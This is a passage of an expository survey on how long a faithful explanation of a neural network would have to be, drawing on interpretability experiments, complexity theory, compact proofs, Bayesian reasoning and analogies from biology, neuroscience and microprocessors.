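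*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limited the number of active neurons instead. Its small model, trained on children's stories, has 8,192 neurons in each MLP but uses only 8 at a time. Written explanations correctly predicted whether a neuron was active 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to match that loss. In a test on 15 prompts, a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a prediction. However, each circuit covered a single prompt, and the researchers found the circuits by setting all other neurons to zero, much as in the replication's nonsense task.

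## What theory says about the length of explanations

A failed search for a short explanation doesn't show that none exists, as the case of modular multiplication illustrates. A mathematical argument could in principle do better, because it can cover explanations nobody has thought of. Theorists have results on whether a short explanation must exist, how hard it is to find, whether it is the only one, and how to measure its value. Most of these results depend on assumptions that may not hold for large language models.

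### The bias towards simple functions

One reason to expect short explanations is that training tends to produce simple functions. A function here is a table that lists the output for every possible combination of inputs. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) studies functions with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. There are 2⁷ = 128 combinations of inputs, so each function can be written as a string of 128 zeros and ones, and there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such functions. The paper measures a function's complexity by how well its string compresses. The function that copies its first input is 64 zeros followed by 64 ones, which compresses well, while a typical random string hardly compresses.

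They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially with its complexity:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

Here K(f) is the complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants. The number of functions grows exponentially with complexity, but each complex function is less likely to appear, and in a network with ordinary starting weights these two trends roughly cancelled. Such a network was about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, whereas a function picked uniformly at random from the full list would almost always be complex.

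To find out whether this bias helps learning, the researchers trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 training answers, and one picked at random from these does no better than chance on the other inputs. The trained networks did much better when the function they had to learn was simple. Networks that started from much larger random weights had a weaker bias and generalised significantly worse on simple functions. Both kinds of network did poorly on very complex functions.

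Ordinary training doesn't pick weights at random, so it might have a different bias. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* In each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks on a small task, such as telling images apart, and counted how often training produced each function. They compared these counts with estimates of how often random weights that fit the training data would give the same function. The two agreed closely across several architectures and training methods, even though the estimated probabilities ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude. The bias therefore seems to come mainly from how weights determine functions, and training preserves it.

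This is good evidence that small networks are no more complicated than they need to be, but only compared with other functions that fit the same data. Even the simplest function that predicts text as well as a modern language model may take an extremely long description. The experiments also measured only the networks' outputs, and a simple pattern of outputs doesn't guarantee that the steps producing it are easy to follow.

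### Why a much shorter explanation must err

An argument from algorithmic information theory seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function that approximates the model. If the model computes a function f, the Kolmogorov complexity of f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Rao's central theorem is that an explanation shorter than K(f) by more than a fixed constant must give a different answer from the model on at least one input. If it agreed with the model on every input, it would provide a program for f shorter than the shortest one, which is impossible.

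The theorem requires almost no assumptions, but its conclusion is weak. An explanation that failed only on one string of random characters would satisfy it, and that failure would not matter in practice.

K(f) can also be far smaller than the size of the weights. The network that adds modulo 113 has about 226,000 weights, but the training program and random seed are enough to regenerate them all. The program might take up a few kilobytes, so the network's Kolmogorov complexity would be at most that. Yet someone who had read only the program wouldn't know how the network adds. This method doesn't give a short description of a language model, because the description would have to include the training text.

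Rao also relates an explanation's length to its error. If a model is "α-compressible", some explanation with an error of at most δ has a length of at most

c × δ^(−α)

where c is a constant. With α = 1, halving the error at most doubles the length, and with α = 5 it multiplies the length by up to 32. This is a definition and not a discovery about neural networks, but it gives optimists and sceptics a number to disagree about.

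Rao describes a general method for explaining smooth functions, which divides the space of inputs into a grid and lists one output for each cell. With ten steps along each dimension, a function of two inputs needs 100 cells and a function of a hundred inputs needs 10¹⁰⁰. Some smooth functions do need descriptions that grow this fast, but the average of a hundred numbers can be described in one line. So we can't infer much about the length of a particular network's explanation from its number of inputs alone.

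Neither of these arguments shows what people can understand. The bias makes needless complexity unlikely but doesn't limit the complexity that modeling text requires. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, even if no person could follow that program.

Training might have a short theory even if individual trained networks have no short explanation. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging and will mainly predict aggregate quantities, such as performance on new data. They compare this theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology. They don't want it to describe everything, noting that a map at the full resolution of the world would be as large as the world. Such a theory could accurately predict a model's loss without explaining how the model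 adds 36 and 59.

### Many skills of falling frequency

A 2023 hypothesis by Eric Michaud and colleagues suggests how the length of an explanation might grow with its coverage. They proposed that a model's ability consists of many separate skills, some useful far more often than others, and that models learn the most useful ones first. If usefulness follows a power law, the loss can fall smoothly as models grow, even though each skill is either present or absent.

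A simple version of the calculation goes as follows. Rank the skills by how much each lowers the loss, and suppose that everything after the *n*th skill accounts for a share of about n^(−a) of the total. Explaining the first n skills then gives a coverage of 1 − n^(−a). If every skill takes the same length ℓ to explain, the total length needed for a coverage of C is about

ℓ × (1 − C)^(−1/a)

This has the same form as Rao's formula, with 1 − C as the error and 1/a in place of α. The number of skills to explain depends enormously on a:

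| Value of a | Skills for 50% coverage | Skills for 90% | Skills for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 100,000 | 10 billion |

At 100 bytes per skill, a 300-kilobyte manual has room for 3,000 skills. It would cover about 98% of the total if a is 0.5 and about 80% if a is 0.2. Covering 99% with a at 0.2 would take a terabyte, five times the size of the weights in the earlier hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters. The formula overestimates the length needed for such high coverage, because a real model has learned only a limited number of skills. If it has learned a billion, explaining 99% of its own performance takes about 90 million of them, or 9 gigabytes.

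If this picture is right, a researcher could find a short explanation for almost any common skill, even though an explanation of the whole model would be far too long to read. Successful case studies would then give little evidence about the length of the full explanation.

Nobody has measured *a* for explanations that people can understand. The closest evidence is the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to their GPT-4 dictionaries. In that curve, the part of the error that larger dictionaries can remove shrinks as n^(−0.163), which is close to the bottom row of the table. But the curve describes features and variance in activations, not skills and loss, so it is only a hint.

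The calculation also assumes that skills have nothing in common, but some share features, as sums and journal citations do in Claude 3.5 Haiku. If most rare skills reuse parts of common ones, the explanation's length would grow more slowly than in the table. If many rare skills are isolated facts, they share less, although each may take fewer than 100 bytes to state.

### How hard it is to find a circuit

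Even if a network has a small circuit for some behaviour, finding it can be hard. A network of 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible subsets, so trying them all is infeasible. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied whether a cleverer method could always succeed. Their results are for plain layered networks, like the MLPs inside transformers.

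Adolfi and colleagues call a set of neurons a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output as the whole network when everything else is removed. Given a network, one input and a number u, the basic task is to find a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons, if one exists. They proved that this task is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size, and most computer scientists believe that there isn't one. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the task belongs to a class that they believe is harder still.

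Finding the smallest circuit is hard even in a shallow network. Approximating it is also hard, at least in the ways that Adolfi and colleagues considered. On standard assumptions, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest one. Finding a small set of neurons to patch, or a small set whose ablation changes the output, is also NP-hard.

Some more modest tasks are easy. A program can find neurons that are active on every example of a concept and inactive on a set of other examples by checking each neuron in turn. It can also easily find what the paper calls a quasi-minimal circuit, which is sufficient and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. To do this, it removes neurons one by one until the output changes, then puts the last one back. That neuron is essential to the remaining circuit, but many of the others may be unnecessary.

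Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular search methods such as ACDC, which removes a connection whenever doing so makes little difference, in effect solve the easier problem. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that two published circuits contain many unnecessary connections.

These are worst-case results, however. A proof of hardness shows that any fast method would fail on some networks, and theorists usually construct such networks by encoding a known hard problem in the weights. There is no particular reason to expect training to produce them. Fitting a neural network to data is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet engineers do it routinely. Programs for solving standard NP-complete logic problems often work on large practical examples too, and Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could convert some circuit problems into that form.

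Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the evidence so far is against it. They point to experiments in which search methods disagreed with each other or found unfaithful circuits. These results are fair evidence that current methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence that finding circuits in trained networks is hard, since other methods might do better on the same models. Practitioners use fast methods that aren't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit. The method in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, requires computation that grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model.

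The theorems also concern only the search for a set of neurons. A researcher who has found the smallest circuit still has to work out what it does.

### Many explanations of one network

People who reverse-engineer a network usually assume there is one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks so small that they could list the possible explanations. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

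They first looked for circuits by trying every way of removing parts of the network, and found 85 that still got every answer right. They then tried to interpret each circuit as a set of logic gates, accepting an interpretation if every neuron's activations matched its assigned gate. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, for a total of 45,543.

One neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 2 when both are 1. It computes OR if outputs above 0.5 count as "true", and AND if the threshold is 1.5. The neuron's activations alone give no reason to choose one threshold over the other.

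The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One algorithm for XOR checks that "A or B" is true and "A and B" is false. Another checks whether either "A and not B" or "B and not A" is true. For each algorithm, they searched for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. They tested a match by changing a step in the algorithm, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking that the outputs still agreed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

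The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations found by the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number of matches found by the second rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation under the first approach, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match under the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone had 3,209 valid circuits.

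*The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) notes that researchers can likewise find several distinct circuits for the same behaviour in a language model, depending on how they do the analysis.

A related problem is how freely a researcher may translate between activations and the steps of an algorithm. Suppose a layer only passes A and B along unchanged. If the translation may be any function at all, it can compute "A and B" itself, and the researcher will report an AND step that the layer never performed. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that, without restrictions on the translation, this kind of matching becomes trivial, so a successful match would reflect the translation's flexibility and provide no information about the network.

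The usual remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as directions in the activations. This rules out the trick in the example, because no single direction gives "A and B" from A and B without a further step. But the restriction assumes something about how networks represent things, and features that need more than one direction, such as days of the week, suggest that this assumption doesn't always hold.

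One reply to Méloux and colleagues is that their tests were too lenient. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise they added, so the tests can rule out few explanations, and one that gets every answer right may still include many unnecessary parts. Stricter tests can distinguish between rival explanations, as they did with the clock and the pizza. Méloux and colleagues agree that stricter criteria could help, particularly a requirement to account for every part of the network that the explanation leaves out. They doubt that simplicity alone would be enough, because it seems arbitrary to reject an entirely different explanation for having one extra neuron.

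Another reply is that an explanation needn't be unique to be useful. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, for example, posit different things but make the same predictions. If two explanations both predict what a model will do and show how to change it, an engineer can use either. This seems right for many practical purposes, but explanations that agree on the tested cases may disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

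Sun and Toneva take a third approach and test whether two models work the same way without describing how either works. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, four that sort the numbers first and two that rely on counting. They then made 100 networks for each algorithm and compared the networks' activations. The average similarity score was 0.43 among different sorting algorithms but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the indirect-object task, the average was 0.73 among GPT-2 models, 0.92 among Pythia models and 0.13 between the two families. Activations therefore contain information about which broad method a network uses, even if many detailed descriptions fit. This matters for the length of explanations because an explanation of a small model might sometimes work for a larger one too.

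Non-uniqueness mainly weakens the inference from "this short explanation passes the tests" to "this is what the network does". It does not by itself count against the expectation that a short explanation exists, since only one of the many explanations has to be short.

### Proofs as a test of understanding

A more demanding test would help if many explanations pass the usual ones. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross and colleagues used explanations of a model to prove a minimum accuracy for it. Running a small model on every input proves its exact accuracy, but that proof is very long. Someone who understands the model should be able to skip most of the inputs. A better explanation should give a shorter proof, a higher minimum accuracy, or both.

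In one experiment, 151 transformers were trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. Their method is easy to understand. The head attends much more strongly to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1, and copies what it attends to. On average, the models are right on 99.92% of the 17 million possible lists.

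Gross and colleagues tried 102 ways of turning this explanation into a proof. They approximated a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

| Method of proof | Operations (approximate) | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use the separation into attending, copying and a direct path | 34 million | 95.3% |
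| Use the rest of the explanation as well | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second method works because attention produces a weighted average. If the model is right on certain lists with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on lists that mix them, so the proof needs to check far fewer cases. The proof is about four million times shorter as a result, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

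The third method uses the fact that the head attends mainly to large numbers. It groups the sufficiently small numbers in a list and assumes that the model copies whichever of them would hurt its performance most. Worst-case assumptions like this one fill every gap in the explanation, whereas ordinary ablation would use zeros or averages.

The cruder method in the last row shows how much the guarantee can depend on the details of the proof. Two parts of a model may both depend on the same number in the list. If the proof works out the worst case for each part separately, it may assume that the number is 3 for one part and 50 for the other, which can't happen. Separating the shared effect from the rest avoids much of this problem and doubles the guarantee.

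These results support the idea that understanding shortens proofs. Gross and colleagues also counted the free numbers in each proof that have to be measured, and longer proofs tended to have more. But the one-sentence explanation, which most people would call complete, guarantees only about 70% accuracy for a model that is almost never wrong. Running the model on 10,000 random lists would give an estimate of its accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point. The proofs are useful mainly for grading explanations, and so far only for very simple models.

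The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. The attention pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, each roughly a simple pattern plus a small, noise-like remainder. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of remainders, the error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the guarantee was useless.

Suppose, for example, that there are 10,000 errors of size 0.001. They add up to 10 if they all push in the same direction, but typically to about 0.1 if their directions are unrelated. A proof has to allow for 10 unless it can show that the errors cancel, and the only way to show this may be to do all the multiplication. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors fail to build up. The problem would presumably be much worse in a large model with many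 layers.

### Heuristic arguments

A natural alternative to proof is a well-founded estimate. Gross and colleagues mention this possibility, and the Alignment Research Center, which funded their project, has made it a research programme. Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu set out the basic idea in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). A heuristic argument treats quantities as unrelated unless someone has given a reason to think they are related. In the example above, this would give an estimate of about 0.1 for the total error.

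A heuristic argument can be wrong, and new information can overturn it, whereas a proof stays valid whatever anyone learns later. Suppose a model has two safeguards, each of which fails on 1% of inputs. From those rates alone, a proof can show only that both fail together on at most 1% of inputs. A heuristic argument treats the failures as independent until there is evidence otherwise, so its first estimate is 1% of 1%, or one input in 10,000. If someone then notices that both safeguards tend to fail on very long inputs, the estimate goes up.

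This suggests that we can also judge an explanation by whether it lists the relationships that matter, so that an estimate is right even if it treats everything else as unrelated. The explanation's length is the length of that list. Random-looking noise no longer ruins the result, provided it really behaves like noise. But treating everything else as unrelated can hide coincidences that could cause rare failures.

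The heuristic arguments programme has not yet handled networks of substantial size. In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 test of the programme, the *AlgZoo* challenge, researchers don't fully understand even the model with 432 parameters. Heuristic arguments offer a promising definition of what a good explanation should achieve, but researchers can't yet use them to work out how long an explanation of a language model would have to be.

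## How far prior beliefs should decide the question

Neither experiments nor theory has settled how long a full explanation of a large network would have to be, so people's answers still depend partly on their priors, the probabilities they gave to claims before considering the evidence at hand. The two commenters under Hubinger's post argued mainly about how much weight priors should still have.

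In the original version of *In defense of probably wrong mechanistic models*, Hubinger wrote that the inside of an AI is always messier than people think. One commenter, who had gone into biology research twelve years earlier, called this exactly wrong. They had expected living things to be messy and impossible to interpret but found them far less so, and thought neural networks were turning out the same way. But they added that the simple structure is often not the one people guessed in advance. Hubinger accepted the correction and changed "messier" to "weirder".

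The other commenter, who worked on interpretability, replied that the results from Olah's team should make people less confident only in the extreme views that networks are completely uninterpretable or extremely easy to interpret. People's views on whether humans can understand these models would therefore still depend largely on their priors, or on evidence from other fields.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that for decades the conventional wisdom was that models were inscrutable black boxes. Anyone who believed that would learn a lot from a readable curve detector.

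### Updating on two kinds of evidence

A small calculation shows when the interpretability researcher's reply holds. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by its likelihood, which is how probable the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true. Dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the new probabilities. Consider three hypotheses about a large language model:

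- Mostly simple. A short explanation covers most of the model's performance.
- Mixed. Many parts have short explanations, but explaining the rest would take an enormous amount of text.
- Mostly opaque. The readable parts are rare exceptions.

All the probabilities here are invented for illustration. Suppose someone thinks the probability that networks are mostly simple is 0.2, that they are mixed 0.5, and that they are mostly opaque 0.3. They then learn that researchers have explained several parts of networks, which the researchers chose themselves. The probability of such successes is 1 if networks are mostly simple, 0.9 if they are mixed and 0.2 if they are mostly opaque. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching likelihood gives 0.20, 0.45 and 0.06, and dividing these by their sum, 0.71, gives new probabilities of about 0.28, 0.63 and 0.08. Belief in opacity has fallen sharply,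 but "mixed" is still 2.25 times as probable as "mostly simple", compared with 2.5 times before.

Next, the same person learns that an explanation accounts for little of a model's performance, as OpenAI found with its dictionary for GPT-4. Suppose the likelihood of such a result is 0.1 under "mostly simple", 0.6 under "mixed" and 0.8 under "mostly opaque". The probabilities of the three views then become about 0.06, 0.80 and 0.14. The table repeats the calculation for people who start out more optimistic or more sceptical, with the probabilities in the same order.

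| Starting view | Prior | After hand-picked successes | After low coverage as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.28, 0.63, 0.08 | 0.06, 0.80, 0.14 |
| Optimist | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 0.65, 0.34, 0.01 | 0.23, 0.74, 0.03 |
| Sceptic | 0.05, 0.35, 0.60 | 0.10, 0.65, 0.25 | 0.02, 0.65, 0.33 |

The successes change the sceptic's mind, but the optimist's view barely changes. The coverage measurement affects the optimist most. After both pieces of evidence, all three people think "mixed" is the most probable, although the optimist still gives "mostly simple" more than ten times the probability that the sceptic does.

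The interpretability researcher seems right about hand-picked successes, but priors matter less once someone has measured coverage. Hubinger's 2022 post predates most of the coverage measurements.

The calculation so far counts only the successes, so it doesn't reproduce the claim that belief in networks being very easy to understand should also fall. Olah's team also reported thousands of hours of work, including months on ten neurons, and found many neurons with several meanings. These difficulties would be surprising if networks were very easy to understand. Lowering the first likelihood from 1 to 0.5 to account for them changes the undecided person's probabilities to 0.16, 0.74 and 0.10, so both extremes become less probable.

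People can also disagree about the likelihoods. An optimist might say that today's methods are crude and would often give low coverage even if networks were mostly simple. If the likelihood of low coverage under "mostly simple" is 0.4 instead of 0.1, the undecided person ends at 0.20, 0.68 and 0.12. The two pieces of evidence together then leave "mostly simple" at its starting value. Much of the dispute is therefore about how good the methods are, which researchers can test.

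The likelihoods for "mostly opaque" are the hardest to set, because the hypothesis covers so many possibilities. In his post, Hubinger makes a similar point about whether AIs will run explicit search processes. He thinks "something weirder" is nearly always more probable than any specific proposal but predicts almost nothing. If someone gives opacity a high prior without saying what they expect researchers to find, no result will count strongly against it.

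### Hand-picked cases and failed searches

Successful explanations that researchers select for publication give little evidence of how common simple explanations are. Suppose a team publishes explanations of ten neurons. To find those ten, it would have had to examine about 11 neurons if 90% of the network's neurons have simple explanations, and about 100 if only 10% do. The published article could look the same in both cases unless the team also reports how many neurons it examined.

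A random sample is much more informative than ten successes from an unknown number of attempts. Suppose the team picks ten neurons at random and can explain six of them. The probability of this result is about 21% if half of all neurons are explainable, 1% if nine in ten are, and 0.01% if one in ten is, so the result would be strong evidence against the last two possibilities.

Some newer studies come closer to this. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but they chose the prompts themselves. Selection can also favour sceptics. ARC published *AlgZoo* as a collection of counter-examples, so its models are weak evidence of how often small networks are hard to explain.

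A failed search is also weaker evidence than proof that no short explanation exists. If *p* is the prior probability that one exists, and *q* is the chance that the search would find it if it did, then after a failure

probability that one exists = *p*(1 − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *q*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose the prior probability *p* that a network has simple features is 0.5, and *q* is the chance that a method finds them if they exist. If the method fails, the probability falls to 0.09 when *q* is 0.9, but only to 0.41 when *q* is 0.3. Researchers can estimate *q* by trying the method on artificial cases where they know the answer. When Korznikov and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders this way, the autoencoders missed most of the true features. If a sparse autoencoder fails to explain a language model, that should therefore lower belief in simple features only a little.

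### Circuits in bacteria

When experiments leave so much open, evidence from other fields matters more. *Book Review*, an essay on Uri Alon's textbook *An Introduction to Systems Biology*, describes the same change of mind as the former biology researcher. The reviewer recalls a talk by a biologist who had produced an electronic circuit with a program that imitates evolution. An electrical engineer refused to analyse the circuit because nobody had designed it for people to understand. The biologist thought organisms had the same problem. The reviewer used to agree, and to say the same of deep neural networks, but Alon's book was a major reason the reviewer abandoned that view.

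One of the book's examples is a map of how proteins called transcription factors switch genes on and off in the bacterium *E. coli*. The map has 424 nodes and 519 connections. If the connections were random, each would have a 1 in 424 chance of leading back to the node it started from, so there should be about 1.2 such loops, but there are 40. In another pattern, the feed-forward loop, one factor controls a second and both control the same target. A random network would have about 1.7 of these, and the real one has 42. If the target needs both factors and the second takes time to build up, a brief signal has no effect, so the loop can filter out noise.

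Other mechanisms look wasteful until someone works out their purpose. When a cell reads RNA, its machinery binds a molecule, uses energy on a side reaction and then pauses before continuing, which gives molecules of the wrong kind time to fall off. Suppose 10 of 1,000 bound molecules are wrong, and that nine of those 10 fall off during the pause, compared with only 99 of the 990 right ones. The share of wrong molecules drops from 1% to about 0.1%. Sceptics should therefore be careful about treating the unexplained part of a network as noise.

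The reviewer thinks that biological designs are understandable partly because they have to work reliably in noisy conditions, and few designs can. One group of researchers ran a brute-force search for chemical systems that could lay out a body plan reliably. Only a few small regions of the possible settings worked, and the systems in all of them used a similar mechanism.

One reader of the review objected that a textbook is more likely to include mechanisms that biologists already understand. The loop counts partly address this objection because they cover the whole map, not just favourite examples, and include a comparison with random networks. But they don't measure how much of the map biologists understand. Even if no two feed-forward loops shared a connection, the 42 loops would contain only 126 of the 519 connections, or about a quarter. A biologist can also recognise a loop without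 knowing what its genes do.

Some of the apparent simplicity may come from the way biologists talk. The review describes transcription factors as a cell's internal model of its environment. John Wentworth, who worked on systems biology before the theory of agency, said on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2022) that biologists describe *E. coli* as gathering information and making decisions, but that their actual models are simple dynamical ones. Such descriptions are short and easy to remember, but they go beyond what the models contain.

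The bacterial network is also much sparser than a language model. It has about 1.2 connections per node, and most nodes take input from at most one other, while a neuron in a dense language model has thousands of connections. Ordinary training doesn't limit the number of connections, so the bacterial network is a better guide to weight-sparse models than to the models people use.

### Lessons from brains

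Brains, with their dense connections, are a closer comparison. The history of neuroscience gives less support to the idea that the first readable parts show how the whole system works. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how neuroscientists first explained recognition through single neurons that respond to, say, a face. Those early findings were real, but neuroscientists later turned to information that many neurons carry jointly, and then to how that joint activity changes over time.

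In the prefrontal cortex, researchers excluded every individually selective neuron and could still tell what task an animal was doing from the joint activity of many others. Someone who had studied only the selective neurons would have missed this. Hu and colleagues think interpretability research on image classifiers has followed a very similar path.

They use this history to separate claims that are easy to confuse. Finding information in a network doesn't show that the network uses it. Researchers can detect an object's category from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Showing that a component matters also doesn't show what it does. Suddenly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their singing immediately, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden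 silencing seems to disturb other regions that the song depends on.

Researchers can know what each part does without knowing how the parts depend on one another. In mice that are waiting to make a movement, both halves of a motor area show preparatory activity. If researchers briefly silence one half, its activity soon returns to normal. If they silence both, the activity doesn't recover before the wait is over. Either half can therefore maintain the plan and restore the other's activity. Researchers who silenced only one half could have concluded that it didn't matter. The backup heads in GPT-2 Small could have misled researchers in the same way.

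Hu and colleagues draw distinctions that help with updating prior beliefs, though they don't assign probabilities. A successful ablation should raise confidence that a component matters for a task. It should raise confidence much less that someone has described the component correctly, and very little that most of the network has a short explanation. Hu and colleagues also recommend looking for what stays the same across models. Circuit-level algorithms have sometimes stayed fairly consistent across training and model size even when the components that carry them out changed. In those cases, an explanation of the algorithm could be shorter and more general than an explanation of the components.

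### Microprocessors and laptops

Neuroscientists have no blueprint of the brain to check their explanations against. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a chip in early home computers. It has about 3,500 transistors, and engineers know exactly how it works. They treated three video games, including *Donkey Kong* and *Space Invaders*, as the chip's "behaviours".

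In one experiment, Jonas and Kording removed each transistor in turn from a simulated microprocessor and checked which games still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. Such a transistor carries out a basic step of logic that the game happens to need, so a neuroscientist who reported finding the *Donkey Kong* transistor would be misdescribing it. Other methods also found patterns in the data, but none revealed the chip's real organisation, in which transistors form logic gates, gates form adders and registers, and these carry out instructions.

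In the experiment, standard methods missed the chip's clear explanation, so a failed analysis of a neural network is weak evidence that no explanation exists. The methods also produced results that looked like discoveries, so a striking ablation result gives little reason to conclude that researchers have understood a network.

Engineered systems might seem to justify more optimism. People understand laptops well, even though no one person understands every part at once, because engineers divide the machine into modules. A programmer can rely on a short description of what the processor does, and a processor designer can rely on a short description of a transistor. The total explanation is very long, but nobody needs to read all of it.

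But laptops are understandable partly because people developed them over decades and understood each piece before building on it. A trained network is more like a finished laptop found by people who had never built one. It may have modules, but nobody chose their boundaries to make descriptions short. One proposal is to train a moderately capable model, work out what its parts do, and then use those parts in training a more capable one. This might bring neural networks closer to ordinary engineering, but systems built one module at a time could be much less competitive than models trained all at once.

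### The irregularity of language

Priors can also come from the subject a model learns. English forms most past tenses with "-ed", but "went", "brought" and "sang" have to be learned separately. English speakers say "strong tea" but "heavy rain", and no rule that a person could state briefly covers all such pairings. *The Cambridge Grammar of the English Language* runs to more than 1,800 pages, though it is not a dictionary and does not cover facts about the world. At 3,000 characters a page, that is over 5 megabytes, about 18 times the length of the hypothetical 300-kilobyte manual for a language model.

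The irregularity of English is a good reason to doubt that any explanation of everything a language model does could be very short. The argument is weaker if the reader already speaks English and doesn't need a list of the exceptions. A full explanation would still have to describe how the model produces them. One description might be enough if the model stores them all in the same way, but not if it handles each with its own small mechanism. We can't tell which is true from the irregularity of English.

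### Positions on whether people can succeed

The clearest statement of optimism is Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which has two versions. In the strong version, people can understand everything important about the behaviour of an intelligence, provided it belongs to a certain class of explanatory complexity. In the weak version, they can understand most of it. The principle would fail if a model relied on many "alien concepts", meaning concepts that people couldn't grasp even with great effort and good explanations.

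Ayonrinde and Jaburi's motivation comes partly from computer science. One general-purpose computer can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Perhaps people with good notes and tools could likewise understand any intelligence in the same class. The comparison is suggestive, but a person with enough paper could also carry out every multiplication in a language model without understanding what it does. They leave the class undefined, and want others to make the principle precise and then prove or refute it. So the principle expresses an optimist's prior but gives a sceptic little reason to adopt it. Even the strong version doesn't limit how long the explanations would be.

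In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford University, argues that neural networks should on the face of it be comparatively easy to understand, because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built. He is replying to sceptics who argue that faithful explanations grow more complex as systems do, until they become useless. Researchers can measure every activation exactly and repeat any experiment, which makes explanations much easier to test than in biology. But this doesn't make the explanations shorter, and Jonas and Kording had the same complete access to their simulated chip. People also designed only the architecture and the training procedure, not the mechanisms that training produced.

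In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that complex systems usually can't be reduced to a few simple mechanisms, and that it may be impossible to compress a model of perhaps a terabyte into something a person can grasp. They also point to years of disappointing practical results, and would rather see researchers start from high-level representations spread across many neurons. Their argument from size is weaker than their argument from results, because a network can have far more weights than its explanation has words, as the one that adds modulo 113 does. The failed searches are better evidence, but how much they count depends on how likely they were to find simple mechanisms if those existed.

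Someone can expect the inside of a neural network to be messy and still expect people to make sense of it. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* predicts that understanding AIs will reveal "an incredible mess", but it also treats the mess as something people could untangle, and warns that doing so would make AIs more capable. On this view, current models may have long explanations because they are inefficient, and better models might have shorter ones.

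Another commenter under Hubinger's post gave a different reason for pessimism, which is that an AI acting in a complicated environment may be computationally irreducible, meaning that the quickest way to find out what it will do is to run it. This may well be true, but it limits prediction more than explanation. In Rule 30, a row of black and white cells changes step by step, and each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. A table with eight entries explains the mechanism completely, yet nobody knows a general shortcut for working out the colour of the middle cell a billion steps later. A network could likewise have a short explanation that doesn't let anyone predict everything the network will do.

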